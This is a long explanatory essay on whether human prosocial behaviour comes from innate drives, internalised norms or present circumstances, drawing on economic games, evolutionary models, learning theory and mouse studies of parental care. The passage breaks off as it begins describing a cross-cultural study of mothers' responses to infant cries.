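# Is human prosocial behaviour innate, internalised or dependent on circumstances?

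## The three possible sources and how to tell them apart

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits other people or follows a cooperative rule, whatever the motive. Examples include rescuing a stranger, sharing food and paying the fare on a tram that is never inspected. Psychologists, economists, biologists and philosophers disagree about where such behaviour comes from. The answer matters for how adults bring up children and how much policing a law needs, and some AI researchers now draw on it when they argue about how to give machines good motives.

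Returning a lost wallet is an ordinary example, which economists have staged in many countries. A woman finds a wallet on a park bench, with cash and the owner's address inside, and takes it back. She may have pictured the owner's distress and felt an urge to end it, an urge nobody taught her. Or her parents may have taught her that finders give things back, and she has held to the rule for so long that she would be ashamed to keep the money even if no one could find out. Or a man on the next bench may have seen her pick the wallet up, and she wants him to think well of her and wants to avoid trouble with the police.

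These explanations correspond to three sources, or layers, of prosocial behaviour: innate drives, internalised norms and present circumstances. This division doesn't come from any single author, though several published schemes come close to it. More than one layer can contribute to the same act, and we can't tell them apart just by watching it. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, describe a person who carries a traveller's suitcase off a train. He may want to help, to steal the suitcase or to get a date with its owner.

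Researchers differ on whether the definition of prosocial behaviour should include the motive. Pfattheicher (2022) reviewed existing definitions and found that nearly all emphasise the welfare of others but differ on intentions, sacrifice and the social setting. Jensen and his co-authors define prosocial behaviour as voluntary behaviour that benefits others, and reserve "truly prosocial" for acts whose goal is the other person's welfare. Since the motive is in dispute, it is safer to leave it out of the definition and investigate it afterwards.

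An innate drive is a motivation or reaction that would develop without teaching. Teaching here includes learning by imitation or through rewards, because otherwise a copied habit would count as innate. The most commonly proposed example is an adult's reaction to a crying infant.

An internalised norm is a learned rule that a person follows for its own sake, even when no one is watching and following it puts them at a disadvantage. A person can know a rule, and even obey it to avoid sanctions, without having internalised it. Jensen and colleagues say that people who have internalised a norm punish themselves with guilt and shame when they break it and reward themselves with pride when they follow it. A bystander who rebukes a rule-breaker despite having nothing to gain gives better evidence of commitment than someone who only complies. This evidence is still imperfect, because a bystander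 with an audience may want a good reputation.

Context-dependent behaviour is behaviour that changes when observation, reward, punishment or other people's conduct changes. Much of this dependence comes from social control, in which others enforce a norm by watching, approving, blaming and punishing. "Innate" and "internalised" describe where a motive came from, whereas "context-dependent" describes how behaviour varies now, so a single reaction can be both innate and context-dependent. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the three as alternatives of the same kind.

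### What "innate" can mean

The word "innate" has caused trouble for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) quotes six meanings that the biologist Patrick Bateson listed in 1991, including "present at birth", "shared by all members of a species" and "not learned". Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later examined 26 proposed definitions in *Innateness and the sciences* (2006) and found problems with all of them. Eight were good enough to be useful, but they are not equivalent, and whether the properties they describe usually occur together is a question for experiment. Four of the meanings matter most for prosocial behaviour.

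Presence at birth is an unreliable test of whether a behaviour is innate. People call much sexual and parental behaviour innate even though it appears only in adulthood, and some learning takes place before birth.

A trait shaped by natural selection can also be learned. Ospreys learn to catch fish with their talons through long practice. Mameli and Bateson point out that selection could have spread a gene that motivates young ospreys to learn this skill, which would make it both an evolved adaptation and a learned skill. In *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, Shea (2012) calls the inference from "this is an adaptation" to "this is not learned" highly unreliable.

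*Universal.* Practically every child comes to believe that water is a liquid, and every one of them learns it from water.

The definition above uses "innate" to mean developing without teaching. This is close to the philosopher Carruthers's use of the word in *Innateness in Mind* to mean simply "unlearned". He treats early appearance, universality and a plausible evolutionary history as evidence of innateness, strongest in combination, but not as part of its definition.

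Innateness is different from heritability, which is the share of the differences within one population that is associated with genetic differences. If everyone in a population has two legs except people who lost one in an accident, genes account for none of the variation in the number of legs, yet hardly anyone would deny that having two legs is innate.

An innate response can still depend on circumstances. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour only if it detects chemical traces of predators while it develops, and it does not have to learn to do this. Motives can be conditional too. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) describes rats that normally avoid a lever associated with very salty water, but approach, sniff and nibble it after an injection that mimics salt deprivation. A human drive to comfort others could likewise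 be innate even if it is strong towards a child, absent towards an enemy, or sometimes overridden by fear.

The other error is to suppose that people can easily unlearn whatever they have learned. Food preferences can be influenced while they form but are hard to change afterwards. Many young birds have to learn who their parents are, and later experience does little to change what they have learned. The human smile, by contrast, appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week after birth, and social life then changes it a great deal. Carruthers adds that people innately dislike bitter tastes but can still come to enjoy them. So if an adult finds it almost impossible to cheat, we can infer very little about whether the reluctance was innate or learned.

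Scientific training does not seem to prevent these errors. In a questionnaire study about birdsong described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a trait innate based on one feature alone, such as its being typical of the species, though the sample of scientists was fairly small.

### Four tests

Each layer, taken alone and in its simplest form, leads to different expectations about when a behaviour should appear and when it should stop.

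| Main source of the behaviour | Does it appear before teaching? | Does it differ with upbringing? | Does it persist in private? | Does it stop when sanctions stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drive | Yes, once the drive has matured | Little | Yes, if the trigger is still there | No |
| Internalised norm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present circumstances | Only once the child can foresee how others will react | Less than with present incentives | No, or only weakly | Yes |

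On paper the pattern across a row identifies the layer. In practice every column has a hole in it.

Early appearance is weaker evidence that a behaviour is innate than it looks, because it is very hard to rule out every relevant experience. Mallard ducklings recognise the call of adult mallards soon after hatching, but they do so better if they have heard their own, quite different, calls inside the egg. Researchers met the same difficulty when they raised animals in isolation to find out which behaviours were innate. The biologist Niko Tinbergen came to accept that such an experiment shows only which feature of the environment did not matter. Similarly, if a one-year-old helps a stranger without having been taught to help, lessons are unnecessary, but a year of receiving help from other people may still have been necessary. Late appearance does not prove that a behaviour is learned either,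 because some innate drives take years to mature.

Comparing how adults behave in different societies is not enough to show whether their behaviour is innate or learned. If adults in one society help strangers often and adults in another rarely do, they may have learned different norms. They may also share an innate strategy that produces different behaviour depending on early hardship, much as a water flea grows armour or not depending on its surroundings. If adults in both societies behave alike, they may all have learned the same thing, because people everywhere learn much the same lessons from living in groups.

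Privacy is an imperfect test because it removes the audience but not people's social expectations, which are their beliefs about what others do (descriptive) and what others approve of (normative). Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, measured how much these expectations matter. Their participants, anonymous and alone at a screen, moved a circle past a red traffic light to a finishing line. Each began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The stated rule was to wait for green, but breaking it brought no penalty and harmed no one. Between 55% and 70% of participants waited, giving up about half their possible earnings.

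Respect for the rule itself probably explains part of that. But when the researchers asked other people to judge the task as spectators, nearly 80% said that most people would find waiting very socially appropriate, and the median guess was that 60% of participants would wait. Further participants then chose whether to wait in a range of cases, which varied in how many others waited and how many people disapproved of jumping the light. Only 22–23% followed the rule in every case. For many of the rest, waiting depended on what they believed about others.

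It is not obvious which layer those others belong to. Their behaviour is context-dependent, since it varies with what other people do, but "keep the rule as long as most people keep it" could also be a norm that they learned and now hold for its own sake. The 22–23% are easier to place, although that figure comes from one arbitrary rule with modest sums at stake.

Behaviour after sanctions end is also hard to interpret. People may go on behaving well out of habit, or because they have not noticed the change, rather than because they have internalised a norm. If they begin to behave badly, they may still have internalised a norm, but one that they follow only while others do. An innate drive could also produce this decline, if natural selection favoured people who help more when their reputation is at stake.

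Agreement between tests with different weaknesses is therefore stronger evidence than any single result. If a behaviour appears in the first year or two of life, in societies that raise children very differently, and adults still show it when unobserved and unrewarded, present circumstances alone can hardly explain it. Few behaviours have been through all four tests in the same form, which is one reason researchers can look at the same literature and reach different conclusions.

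### Two games with money

Economists test privacy and sanctions mostly with small games played for real money, and two of these recur throughout the literature.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. If Anna is given $10 and passes $3 to Ben, she keeps $7. Players who cared only about their own money would pass nothing, but people give up 28% of the sum on average, a figure that Gächter and colleagues cite for comparison with their own task.

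The game rules out bargaining and retaliation, but players may still care about their reputation. When researchers make the choice anonymous, giving falls a great deal but does not vanish, according to the studies that Gęsiarz and Crockett review. The fall is a fair measure of how much an audience matters. The giving that remains is harder to interpret, because concern for Ben, a norm of fairness and a guess about what other people would think all lead to the same $3. It may not even be about the recipient. In one version that Gęsiarz and Crockett describe, the experimenter reduced his own donation to a charity by whatever each person gave, so the charity gained nothing, and people still gave away about 20% of their money. They seem to have valued the giving itself, which economists call a "warm glow".

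The public goods game is about cooperation in a group. Players choose how much to pay into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among everyone. If four players have $10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot, all of them paying in everything turns $40 into $80, and each ends with $20. If nobody pays, each keeps $10. But each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, because it becomes two dollars split four ways. If three players pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the pot grows from $30 to $60 and everyone receives $15, so the fourth player, who also kept the original $10, ends with $25. Each player gains by paying nothing, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone pays than if nobody does.

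Over repeated rounds, contributions decline quickly. Jensen and colleagues report that contributions can stay high if players may spend some of their own money to punish those who hold back. Cooperation then depends on the threat of punishment, but also on players' willingness to punish at their own expense, often in anger, for the benefit of the whole group. Their anger may be an innate reaction to cheats or the mark of a norm they have internalised. So even where circumstances sustain cooperation, innate or internalised motives may create those circumstances. The decline without punishment is ambiguous too, since players who would gladly have paid their share as long as others did will stop when they see someone else profit from paying nothing.

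### How the layers compare with other divisions

Jensen and colleagues also divide prosocial behaviour into three parts, but theirs are concern for others (a motivation directed at another person's welfare), empathy (a feeling similar to the other person's and caused by it) and normativity (the ability to understand, follow and enforce norms). They separate concern from empathy because someone can know or even share what another person feels without wanting to help. For example, a sadist can understand a victim's pain very well and enjoy it.

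These are psychological abilities, whereas the layers are sources, so the two schemes do not match one to one. Concern and empathy are closest to innate drives, and the paper calls the underlying sensitivity to others' needs "possibly innate". Normativity belongs to two layers, because children learn the content of norms, but their eagerness to find norms and hold others to them may not need teaching. Present circumstances are not a separate category in the paper's scheme. They appear mainly as ulterior motives, like those of the man with the suitcase, or as the sanctions through which children learn what their group expects.

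The scheme also describes how its parts affect one another. In this account, early concern for others helps children learn norms against harm and gives them a reason to care about keeping them. Norms in turn determine when help is due, and to whom. If this is right, there will often be no good answer to what percentage of a kind act is innate and what percentage is learned, much as there is no good answer to how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

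Gęsiarz and Crockett come closer to the three layers by distinguishing inborn responses, habits built up through past rewards, and goal-directed choices based on likely consequences. But a habit differs from an internalised norm, because a person can habitually share without believing that people ought to. Goal-directed choice also covers both the person who gives to look generous and the person who gives on principle, whom the three layers separate. They also concede that inborn and habitual responses are hard to tell apart in practice, because both are automatic and neither depends on working out the consequences. Helping quickly and without thinking is therefore not evidence that the impulse is innate.

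## Theories of how innate drives, learned norms and incentives fit together

People who help others give up time, food or safety, and natural selection tends to eliminate traits that leave their owners with fewer descendants. Biologists and economists have therefore had to explain how each of the three layers (innate drives, learned norms and responses to incentives) could have evolved. Psychologists and neuroscientists ask how one brain can combine all three.

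### Relatives and repeated meetings

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if rb > c, where b is the number of offspring the recipient gains, c is the number the helper loses, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene through shared ancestry, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a woman has one fewer child because she helps someone, and the person she helps has three more. If she helps her sister, rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so the gene spreads. If she helps her first cousin, rb is 0.375, which is less than c, so the gene declines.

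People don't have to do this calculation themselves, because selection can produce a reaction to signs of kinship or need. Strangers sometimes show the same signs. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe a proposal that human concern for strangers is parental care extended beyond one's own children. People are more willing to help adults with childlike faces or voices. Across 15 primate species, how much a species shares the care of its young is one of the best predictors of how considerate its members are towards strangers. Fifteen species is a small sample, but the proposal would explain how a drive that evolved to help kin could extend to other people without learning.

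Helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the recipient helps in return. Suppose that each act of help leaves the helper worse off by 1 and the recipient better off by 3, and that after each meeting two people have a probability w of meeting again. Both play "tit-for-tat", which means they help at the first meeting and then copy what the other did last time. Each gains 2 per meeting over an average of 1/(1 − w) meetings, or 2/(1 − w) in total. Someone who never helps gains 3 from their first meeting with a tit-for-tat player and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore better than cheating if 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means that w must be more than 1/3. Helping can also build a good reputation, which can lead third parties to help the helper.

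Reciprocity explains context-dependent behaviour well, since the best strategy is to stop helping when another meeting becomes unlikely. It is much less able to explain why people cooperate when no one is watching. Tit-for-tat also breaks down quickly in larger groups, as Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) point out in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*. Groups can instead punish cheats, which puts cooperation in each member's own interest. But punishers also make a sacrifice, so members who leave punishment to others do better than those who punish. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes this as the second-order free-rider problem.

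### Genes that adapt to culture

Many researchers try to explain how innate drives, learned norms and incentives fit together through gene-culture coevolution, the process by which genes and customs shape each other over many generations. *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality* (Gintis, 2011) explains that learning from one's elders is worthwhile when conditions change too fast for genes to adapt but slowly enough that what parents learned is still useful to their children. Genes can build in responses to conditions that stay the same over many lifetimes, and individuals can learn for themselves about conditions that change within one.

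Customs then become part of the environment to which genes adapt. Once human groups depended on speech, for example, selection favoured a larynx low in the throat, which makes more sounds possible. Similarly, if a group shuns people who refuse to share meat, members who pick up its rules easily may leave more children.

Competition between groups can also spread cooperative norms. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, explain that culture suits this process better than genes do because migration soon mixes the genes of neighbouring groups, while newcomers can adopt local customs. Groups can therefore remain culturally different enough for the more cooperative ones to outcompete the others.

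### Why it can pay to internalise a norm

None of this explains why people would follow a norm for its own sake rather than only when observed. One possible reason is that people misjudge when they can break it without being caught.

Marek and Tomas are two invented shopkeepers. Marek short-changes customers whenever he thinks no one will notice, and Tomas never does. Each has 100 opportunities to cheat, and someone is watching in half of them. Marek misjudges whether he is being watched one time in ten, so he cheats in 45 of the 50 unwatched cases and 5 of the 50 watched ones. He gains €1 each time he cheats, or €50 in total, but loses €20 in future trade each time someone sees him, or €100 in total. He ends up €50 behind Tomas.

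The result depends on the numbers. If discovery cost only €5, Marek would finish €25 ahead. If he misread only one situation in fifty, he would finish €30 ahead even at the higher cost. He could also cheat only when he was almost certain. So Tomas's rule does better where discovery is expensive and people are poor judges of their own certainty, or where customers can tell the two men apart. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that people should prefer partners who find keeping a shared rule rewarding in itself, but notes that such motives are hard to see and easy to fake.

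Delton and colleagues (2011) argued similarly that someone who mistakes a lasting partner for a stranger and cheats them loses a long series of exchanges, whereas someone who is needlessly honest with a stranger loses out only once. Odouard and colleagues object that this argument assumes that everyone plays tit-for-tat and does not apply to large groups.

Gintis (2003) gives a different reason in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*. Most of the norms that children internalise, such as cleanliness, hard work and planning ahead, are good for the children themselves. The capacity to internalise norms can therefore benefit the people who have it overall, and norms that benefit only others can "hitchhike" on it. Gintis argues that people without this capacity could copy the useful habits but would not want to, because people pursue what they value, and in a fast-changing culture their untaught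 desires are a poor guide to what is good for them.

In his model the capacity reduces a person's expected number of descendants by a fraction u, a useful norm raises it by t, and an altruistic norm reduces it by s. If u is 5% and t is 20%, someone with the capacity and the useful norm has a fitness of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, compared with 1 for someone with neither. If she also internalises an altruistic norm that reduces fitness by 10%, hers falls to about 1.03, still above 1. She would have more descendants with the useful norm alone, but in the model schools, rituals and gossip keep the altruistic one in place. Once everyone holds the altruistic norm, it persists if these pressures lead more than a fraction s of those who did not take it from their parents to adopt it.

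The model explains the survival of internalisation better than its origin. While the capacity to internalise norms is rare and people pair at random, it spreads only if (1 + t)(1 − u) is more than 2, so the useful norm would have to more than double a person's number of descendants. The condition is easier to meet if people with the capacity tend to pair with each other, or if parents pass on the norm more reliably than its absence.

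In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated groups whose members at first cared only about material gain. The capacity to internalise norms evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted the punishment of free riders than when they promoted only cooperation. Most individuals became moderately attached to norms. In some runs, a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few were unaffected by norms.

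Kido and Takezawa repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of norms, in groups of 16, over 30,000 generations. More than 80% of individuals came to cooperate when the norm valued punishment highly and cooperation little, but only about 3% did when it gave cooperation the highest possible value and punishment a moderate one. This is probably because those who cooperate on principle can be exploited, whereas those who punish on principle remove the benefit of cheating.

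A small number of people who internalise norms may be enough to raise cooperation in the rest of a population. In simulations by Odouard and colleagues, half of all actions go unseen, and individuals know how likely others are to see them. Internalisers follow the majority of their group even when doing so harms them, so they can adopt a norm of cheating as easily as one of cooperation. Their average share of the population ranged from almost zero to a third. They still raised cooperation among everyone else, most of all when they made up about 10% of the population, because they helped to restart cooperation after it collapsed and made cooperative periods last longer.

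All these results show only what could have evolved under stated assumptions, and they depend heavily on the assumptions about punishment.

### Several motives in one decision

Economists can put the layers into a single formula. *Modelling social norms* reviews a model by Gavrilets in which a person weighs material gain against the discomfort of departing from various standards. A simplified version with two standards is:

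u(x) = −x − ½A(x − y)² − ½B(x − z)²

Here x is the amount a person gives, y is the amount she thinks right and z is the amount she thinks others approve of. A and B are the weights she puts on these two standards. Suppose that y and z are both €10 and A is 0.2. She does best to give €5 if she ignores other people's opinion (B = 0) and €7.50 if she takes it into account (B = 0.2). The internalised norm and the social pressure both increase what she gives, but even together they don't bring it to €10.

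In Gavrilets's model, a person's own norm also drifts towards what she actually does. If the norm moves a tenth of the way each time, a woman who thinks she should give €10 but gives €5 will next time think she should give €9.50. Present circumstances can therefore gradually lower an internalised norm, or raise it if they lead her to give more than she thought necessary.

### Three ways in which the brain controls behaviour

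The formula doesn't specify how a brain stores such motives. Gęsiarz and Crockett explain this with a theory from research on learning, which holds that three systems control behaviour.

The goal-directed system predicts what each possible action would lead to and selects the one with the best result. It is slow and relies on working memory, but it adjusts at once when circumstances change. People use it when they give generously because a future employer is in the room, or when they compare charities to find out which saves the most lives.

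The habitual system stores a value for an action in a given situation, based on how well that action turned out before, without representing its consequences. Researchers demonstrate this by training rats to press a lever for sweetened water and then pairing the water with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing, but those with extensive training continue even though they no longer want the water. Gęsiarz and Crockett suspect that people who give to a charity that gains nothing from their gift are acting on a similar habit.

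The Pavlovian system produces inborn reactions, such as approaching food or withdrawing from pain, and attaches them to new signals. The system can be so inflexible that an animal may keep approaching a signal for food for thousands of trials, even when it gets food only by not approaching. Gęsiarz and Crockett propose that signs of distress can trigger a similar urge to help in someone who feels concern for the sufferer. In experiments, participants led to feel empathy for one person favoured that person unfairly, even when someone else needed help more.

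An internalised norm could be a goal, a habit or both. *How we learn social norms* says it is unclear how the brain stores such norms. The paper suggests that a norm may become one of a person's moral values, a record of what most people do, or a default for uncertain situations.

### When a habit of cooperating fades

A simple rule describes how the habitual system might learn:

V ← V + α(r − V)

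V is the stored value of an action, r is the reward it has just brought, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. After each action, V moves a fraction α of the way towards r. If α is 0.2 and a child receives praise worth 10 whenever he shares, V rises from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, then to 4.88, and eventually comes close to 10.

Now suppose the praise stops. If it was the only reward, r falls to 0 and V shrinks by a fifth each time he shares. If only 6 of the 10 came from praise, and the other 4 from his own satisfaction at having done the right thing, r falls to 4 and V falls towards 4.

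| Times he has shared since the praise stopped | V with no self-approval | V with self-approval worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

If keeping everything is worth 3, the first child stops sharing after the sixth unpraised occasion, while the second never stops. If self-approval were worth only 2, the second child would also stop, after ten such occasions. While both children are still sharing, observers cannot tell a fading habit from an internalised norm. Experiments on cooperative habits face the same difficulty.

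The psychologist Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes how this self-approval could be learned. If adults smile at a child whenever she stands up when a visitor arrives, the feeling of standing up becomes pleasant in itself. Under the simple rule above, however, that pleasure is also a learned value, so it should fade once the smiles stop. A lasting reward seems to depend on a primary reward, meaning one that was not learned.

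### Byrnes's proposal for innate social rewards

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, divides it into two parts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024): a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that genes specify in detail, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He proposes that innate drives in the second part produce reward signals that train the first.

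The problem is how the thought that a friend is pleased with you sets off an innate reaction. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sweetness because the tongue has receptors for it, but no receptor detects that a friend is pleased with you. In Byrnes's view, the cortex learns every concept from scratch and stores it as an unlabelled pattern of activity, so genes cannot specify in advance which pattern means "my friend is pleased".

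Byrnes begins his solution with the example of fear of spiders. The brainstem contains a crude detector for scuttling movements, which makes a person jump and turns her attention to the spider. A learning circuit records what she is thinking about at that moment, so that later the word "spider" alone can make her uneasy. The genes only had to specify a detector for a movement that reliably accompanied spiders, not the concept of a spider.

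Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking could work in the same way, by switching on a signal for "thinking of another person". Through learning, the signal would also switch on when the other person is absent. Byrnes suggests that this signal briefly draws attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment would be part of its picture of the other person, and the innate circuit could respond to it as that person's pleasure or pain.

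*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the rewards this circuit would produce. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire seem happy, and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. "Approval Reward" comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about us, and makes it pleasant to be liked or admired. The circuit can also work in reverse, so that an enemy's suffering feels good.

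Thoughts alone can trigger these rewards. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment. A man who returns money in private could likewise feel rewarded by imagining what his friends would think. That would keep r above zero in the example of the child. It would also make an internalised norm harder to distinguish from a concern for reputation, since imagined approval would sustain the norm in private. It is an open question whether the norm would persist if the person had great power over others.

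Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to kindness. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant, people can relieve their discomfort by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is fine, or coming to see him as an enemy. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of why people don't use these other ways to relieve it more often.

Much of this is hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the learned associations, although anyone who thinks that infants are born with some concepts would reject his starting point. He is less sure about the shift of attention, and calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for "thinking of another person" is.

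Computer simulations give limited support to one part of the idea, that knowing about another's need is different from being affected by it. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man trained artificial agents to keep their own internal state, such as their energy level, within a healthy range (*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, 2024; *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, 2025). Agents learned to share when their own state worsened along with their partner's, but not when they could only observe their partner's state. This is expected, because the learning rule rewarded helping only when the agents' states were linked. The simulations show that such a link can be enough to produce sharing in a simple world, but not that human brains contain one.

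### Do people inherit a special capacity for norms?

People learn specific rules, such as when to take off a hat, but many researchers believe they do so with inherited mental machinery specifically for learning and enforcing such rules. Most of these "norm psychologists" build on a model that Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published in 2006. In it, one innate mechanism detects norms and infers their content, and another stores them and produces the desire to comply and to punish offenders. Norm psychologists point out that norms exist and matter a great deal in every society, that children follow and enforce them early, and that people obey them even when they don't expect to gain anything.

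Heyes accepts these observations but denies that they show an innate mechanism. Reading matters greatly in many societies, yet it is too recent for anyone to have inherited a mechanism for it. Societies with similar problems may have arrived at similar solutions. Early development would be good evidence only if children had too little information to learn from, but adults constantly reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions.

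She also argues that people do not process norms the way the model implies. They confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, adults learned about an invented hunting tool, and their idea of its normal length combined the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths that worked best. In other studies, learning that other people agreed or disagreed with a participant's judgement activated the same brain systems as ordinary rewards and punishments. Outside the laboratory, Western adults seldom make a personal sacrifice to punish a wrong done to someone else when no one is watching.

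The first two findings are weaker evidence than they look. In most groups, people approve of common behaviour, so a mechanism specialised for norms might well use frequency as a clue. Such a mechanism could also act through the ordinary reward system. Heyes replies that norm psychologists would have to specify when the errors caused by relying on frequency were useful to our ancestors. The evidence on punishment counts more strongly against a special motive, but *Human and nonhuman norms* reports considerable disagreement about how often people punish in this way and why.

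In Heyes's alternative, young children follow norms through general learning processes that they share with other animals. They repeat what has brought them rewards and dislike what is unfamiliar. Later, largely through conversation, they learn to think about what others expect and what the rules require. She calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that, like reading, people inherit from their culture. Genes make more modest contributions, such as attention to faces and voices and a stronger response to social rewards.

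The two accounts make different predictions about an experiment in which children protest when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult. Heyes argues that if the children object only because the puppet's action is unfamiliar, they should protest less once it is as familiar as the adult's. If they have inferred a rule, familiarity should make little difference.

The best reply to Heyes is that a gadget this useful would not have remained purely cultural. If people who learned norms faster left more descendants, selection should have favoured genes that reduced the teaching needed, until the ability became innate. Heyes answers that cultural learning may have been so easy and reliable that such genes brought little advantage. She also points to research on fear. People learn to fear snakes especially easily, but apparently because snakes attract their attention, and the learning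 process itself is the same as for flowers. Her example shows that selection can work by adjusting attention and motivation, but it is only indirect evidence about norms, which may have been harder to learn than a fear of snakes.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* takes a position between the two. It argues that approval and disapproval could have passed on norms before any special mechanism for this existed. A scolding does much less harm than eating a poisonous mushroom, and it comes at once, whereas a farmer whose crop fails may never find out which mistake was to blame. The paper allows that selection may then have acted on how rewarding people find approval. Byrnes's Approval Reward would be an innate drive of this kind. It would contain no rules and no mechanism for finding them, but it would give children a lasting reason to learn whatever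 rules the people around them cared about.

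## Brain and body responses to infants in distress

A human infant can't feed itself, keep itself warm or run away, and adults who ignored its cries would have left few descendants. If people have any innate drive to help, the reaction to a crying infant is the most likely example. A cry is also loud and distinctive, so the kind of simple inborn detector that Byrnes proposes could pick it up.

The best evidence about what causes parental care comes from mice, because researchers can switch particular brain cells on or off and see whether the animal's care for pups changes. In humans, researchers mostly observe parents and record their brain activity, which can't establish whether the activity that accompanies care also causes it.

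### Neurons that produce parental care in mice

Virgin female laboratory mice usually look after pups, whereas virgin males usually attack them. A male stops attacking pups around the time his mate gives birth. From then until weaning, he carries stray pups to the nest, grooms them and crouches over them.

In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) traced this care to neurons in the hypothalamus that produce galanin, a signalling molecule. They used a toxin to kill these neurons in mice. Three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 males that lost more than half of the cells cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 male littermates that had the same injection but lacked the gene that switches the toxin on. General brain damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the males still moved and fought normally, although they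 mated less, and killing a different type of cell in the same area had no effect on parenting.

The team also did the reverse, making the galanin neurons of six virgin males sensitive to light and switching them on whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it. When the light was on, they often groomed the pups at length.

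These males had never been fathers, and nobody had taught them to groom a pup. They already had the ability, but the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals, helps suppress it. Virgin males born without a working vomeronasal organ attacked pups much less, and many of them behaved like fathers.

Care can also appear very early. In *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, Jamieson and Kohl (2026) describe young mice of both sexes that abruptly begin looking after younger pups between their 14th and 15th days of life, whatever their earlier social experience. All of them had been cared for by a mother, so experience may still play a part, but this is close to what we would expect of behaviour that develops without teaching.

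Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that the galanin neurons form separate groups, each connected to different parts of the brain. Stimulating the group that leads to a midbrain area involved in movement made mice groom pups more and stopped virgin males from attacking them. Stimulating another group, which leads to the reward system, made mice climb over a barrier to reach pups more often, but it did not change how they treated the pups, and virgin males still attacked. At least in mice, the motivation to approach an infant is therefore separable from the tendency to treat it well.

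### What mice have to learn

Mouse pups that stray from the nest make ultrasonic calls, which mothers use to find them and carry them back. Many virgin females do not respond. In *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015) housed such females with a mother and her litter. They injected some with oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, and others with salt water. Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 females given oxytocin had retrieved a pup, compared with 6 of the 27 given salt water. Females given salt water generally took at least two days to start retrieving.

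The change was partly in how the females heard the calls. In mothers and in virgins that had learned to retrieve, neurons in the left auditory cortex fired reliably when a pup called. In inexperienced virgins, these neurons hardly responded to the calls, although they reacted normally to plain tones. Blocking oxytocin receptors in this area in mice that already retrieved pups made no statistically clear difference, though the test used only a few animals. This result suggests that oxytocin helps with the learning and matters less afterwards.

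Some of this learning comes close to teaching. Jamieson and Kohl report that virgins learn partly by watching the mother and partly because she herds them towards the pups or the nest. In mothers, pregnancy hormones also increase care by acting directly on the galanin neurons. Deleting the receptors for either of two of these hormones from those neurons prevented the usual increase in care during pregnancy.

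Marlin and colleagues deliberately began with females that did not retrieve pups, and McRae, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, excluded virgins that retrieved pups spontaneously. Both studies therefore show that females that don't retrieve pups can learn to, but we can't conclude from them that most females have to learn or that maternal care in mice is mostly learned.

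Their experiment is still useful because it tests whether animals that behave alike also have the same motives. After three to six days with a mother and litter, the virgins retrieved pups as quickly and reliably as mothers did. The researchers then played pup calls from one speaker and white noise from another, with no pups or pup smells present. In the first two minutes, mothers preferred the speaker playing the calls, but the experienced virgins did not. The virgins had learned to give the same care, apparently without becoming attracted to the calls themselves.

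### How people respond to a cry

The largest comparison of human mothers is *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, in which Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017) filmed 684 first-time mothers at home with their infants, aged about five and a half months, in 11 countries, including Cameroon, Japan, Brazil and Belgium. For each mother, they compared what she began to do in the five seconds after a cry started with what she did at other times.

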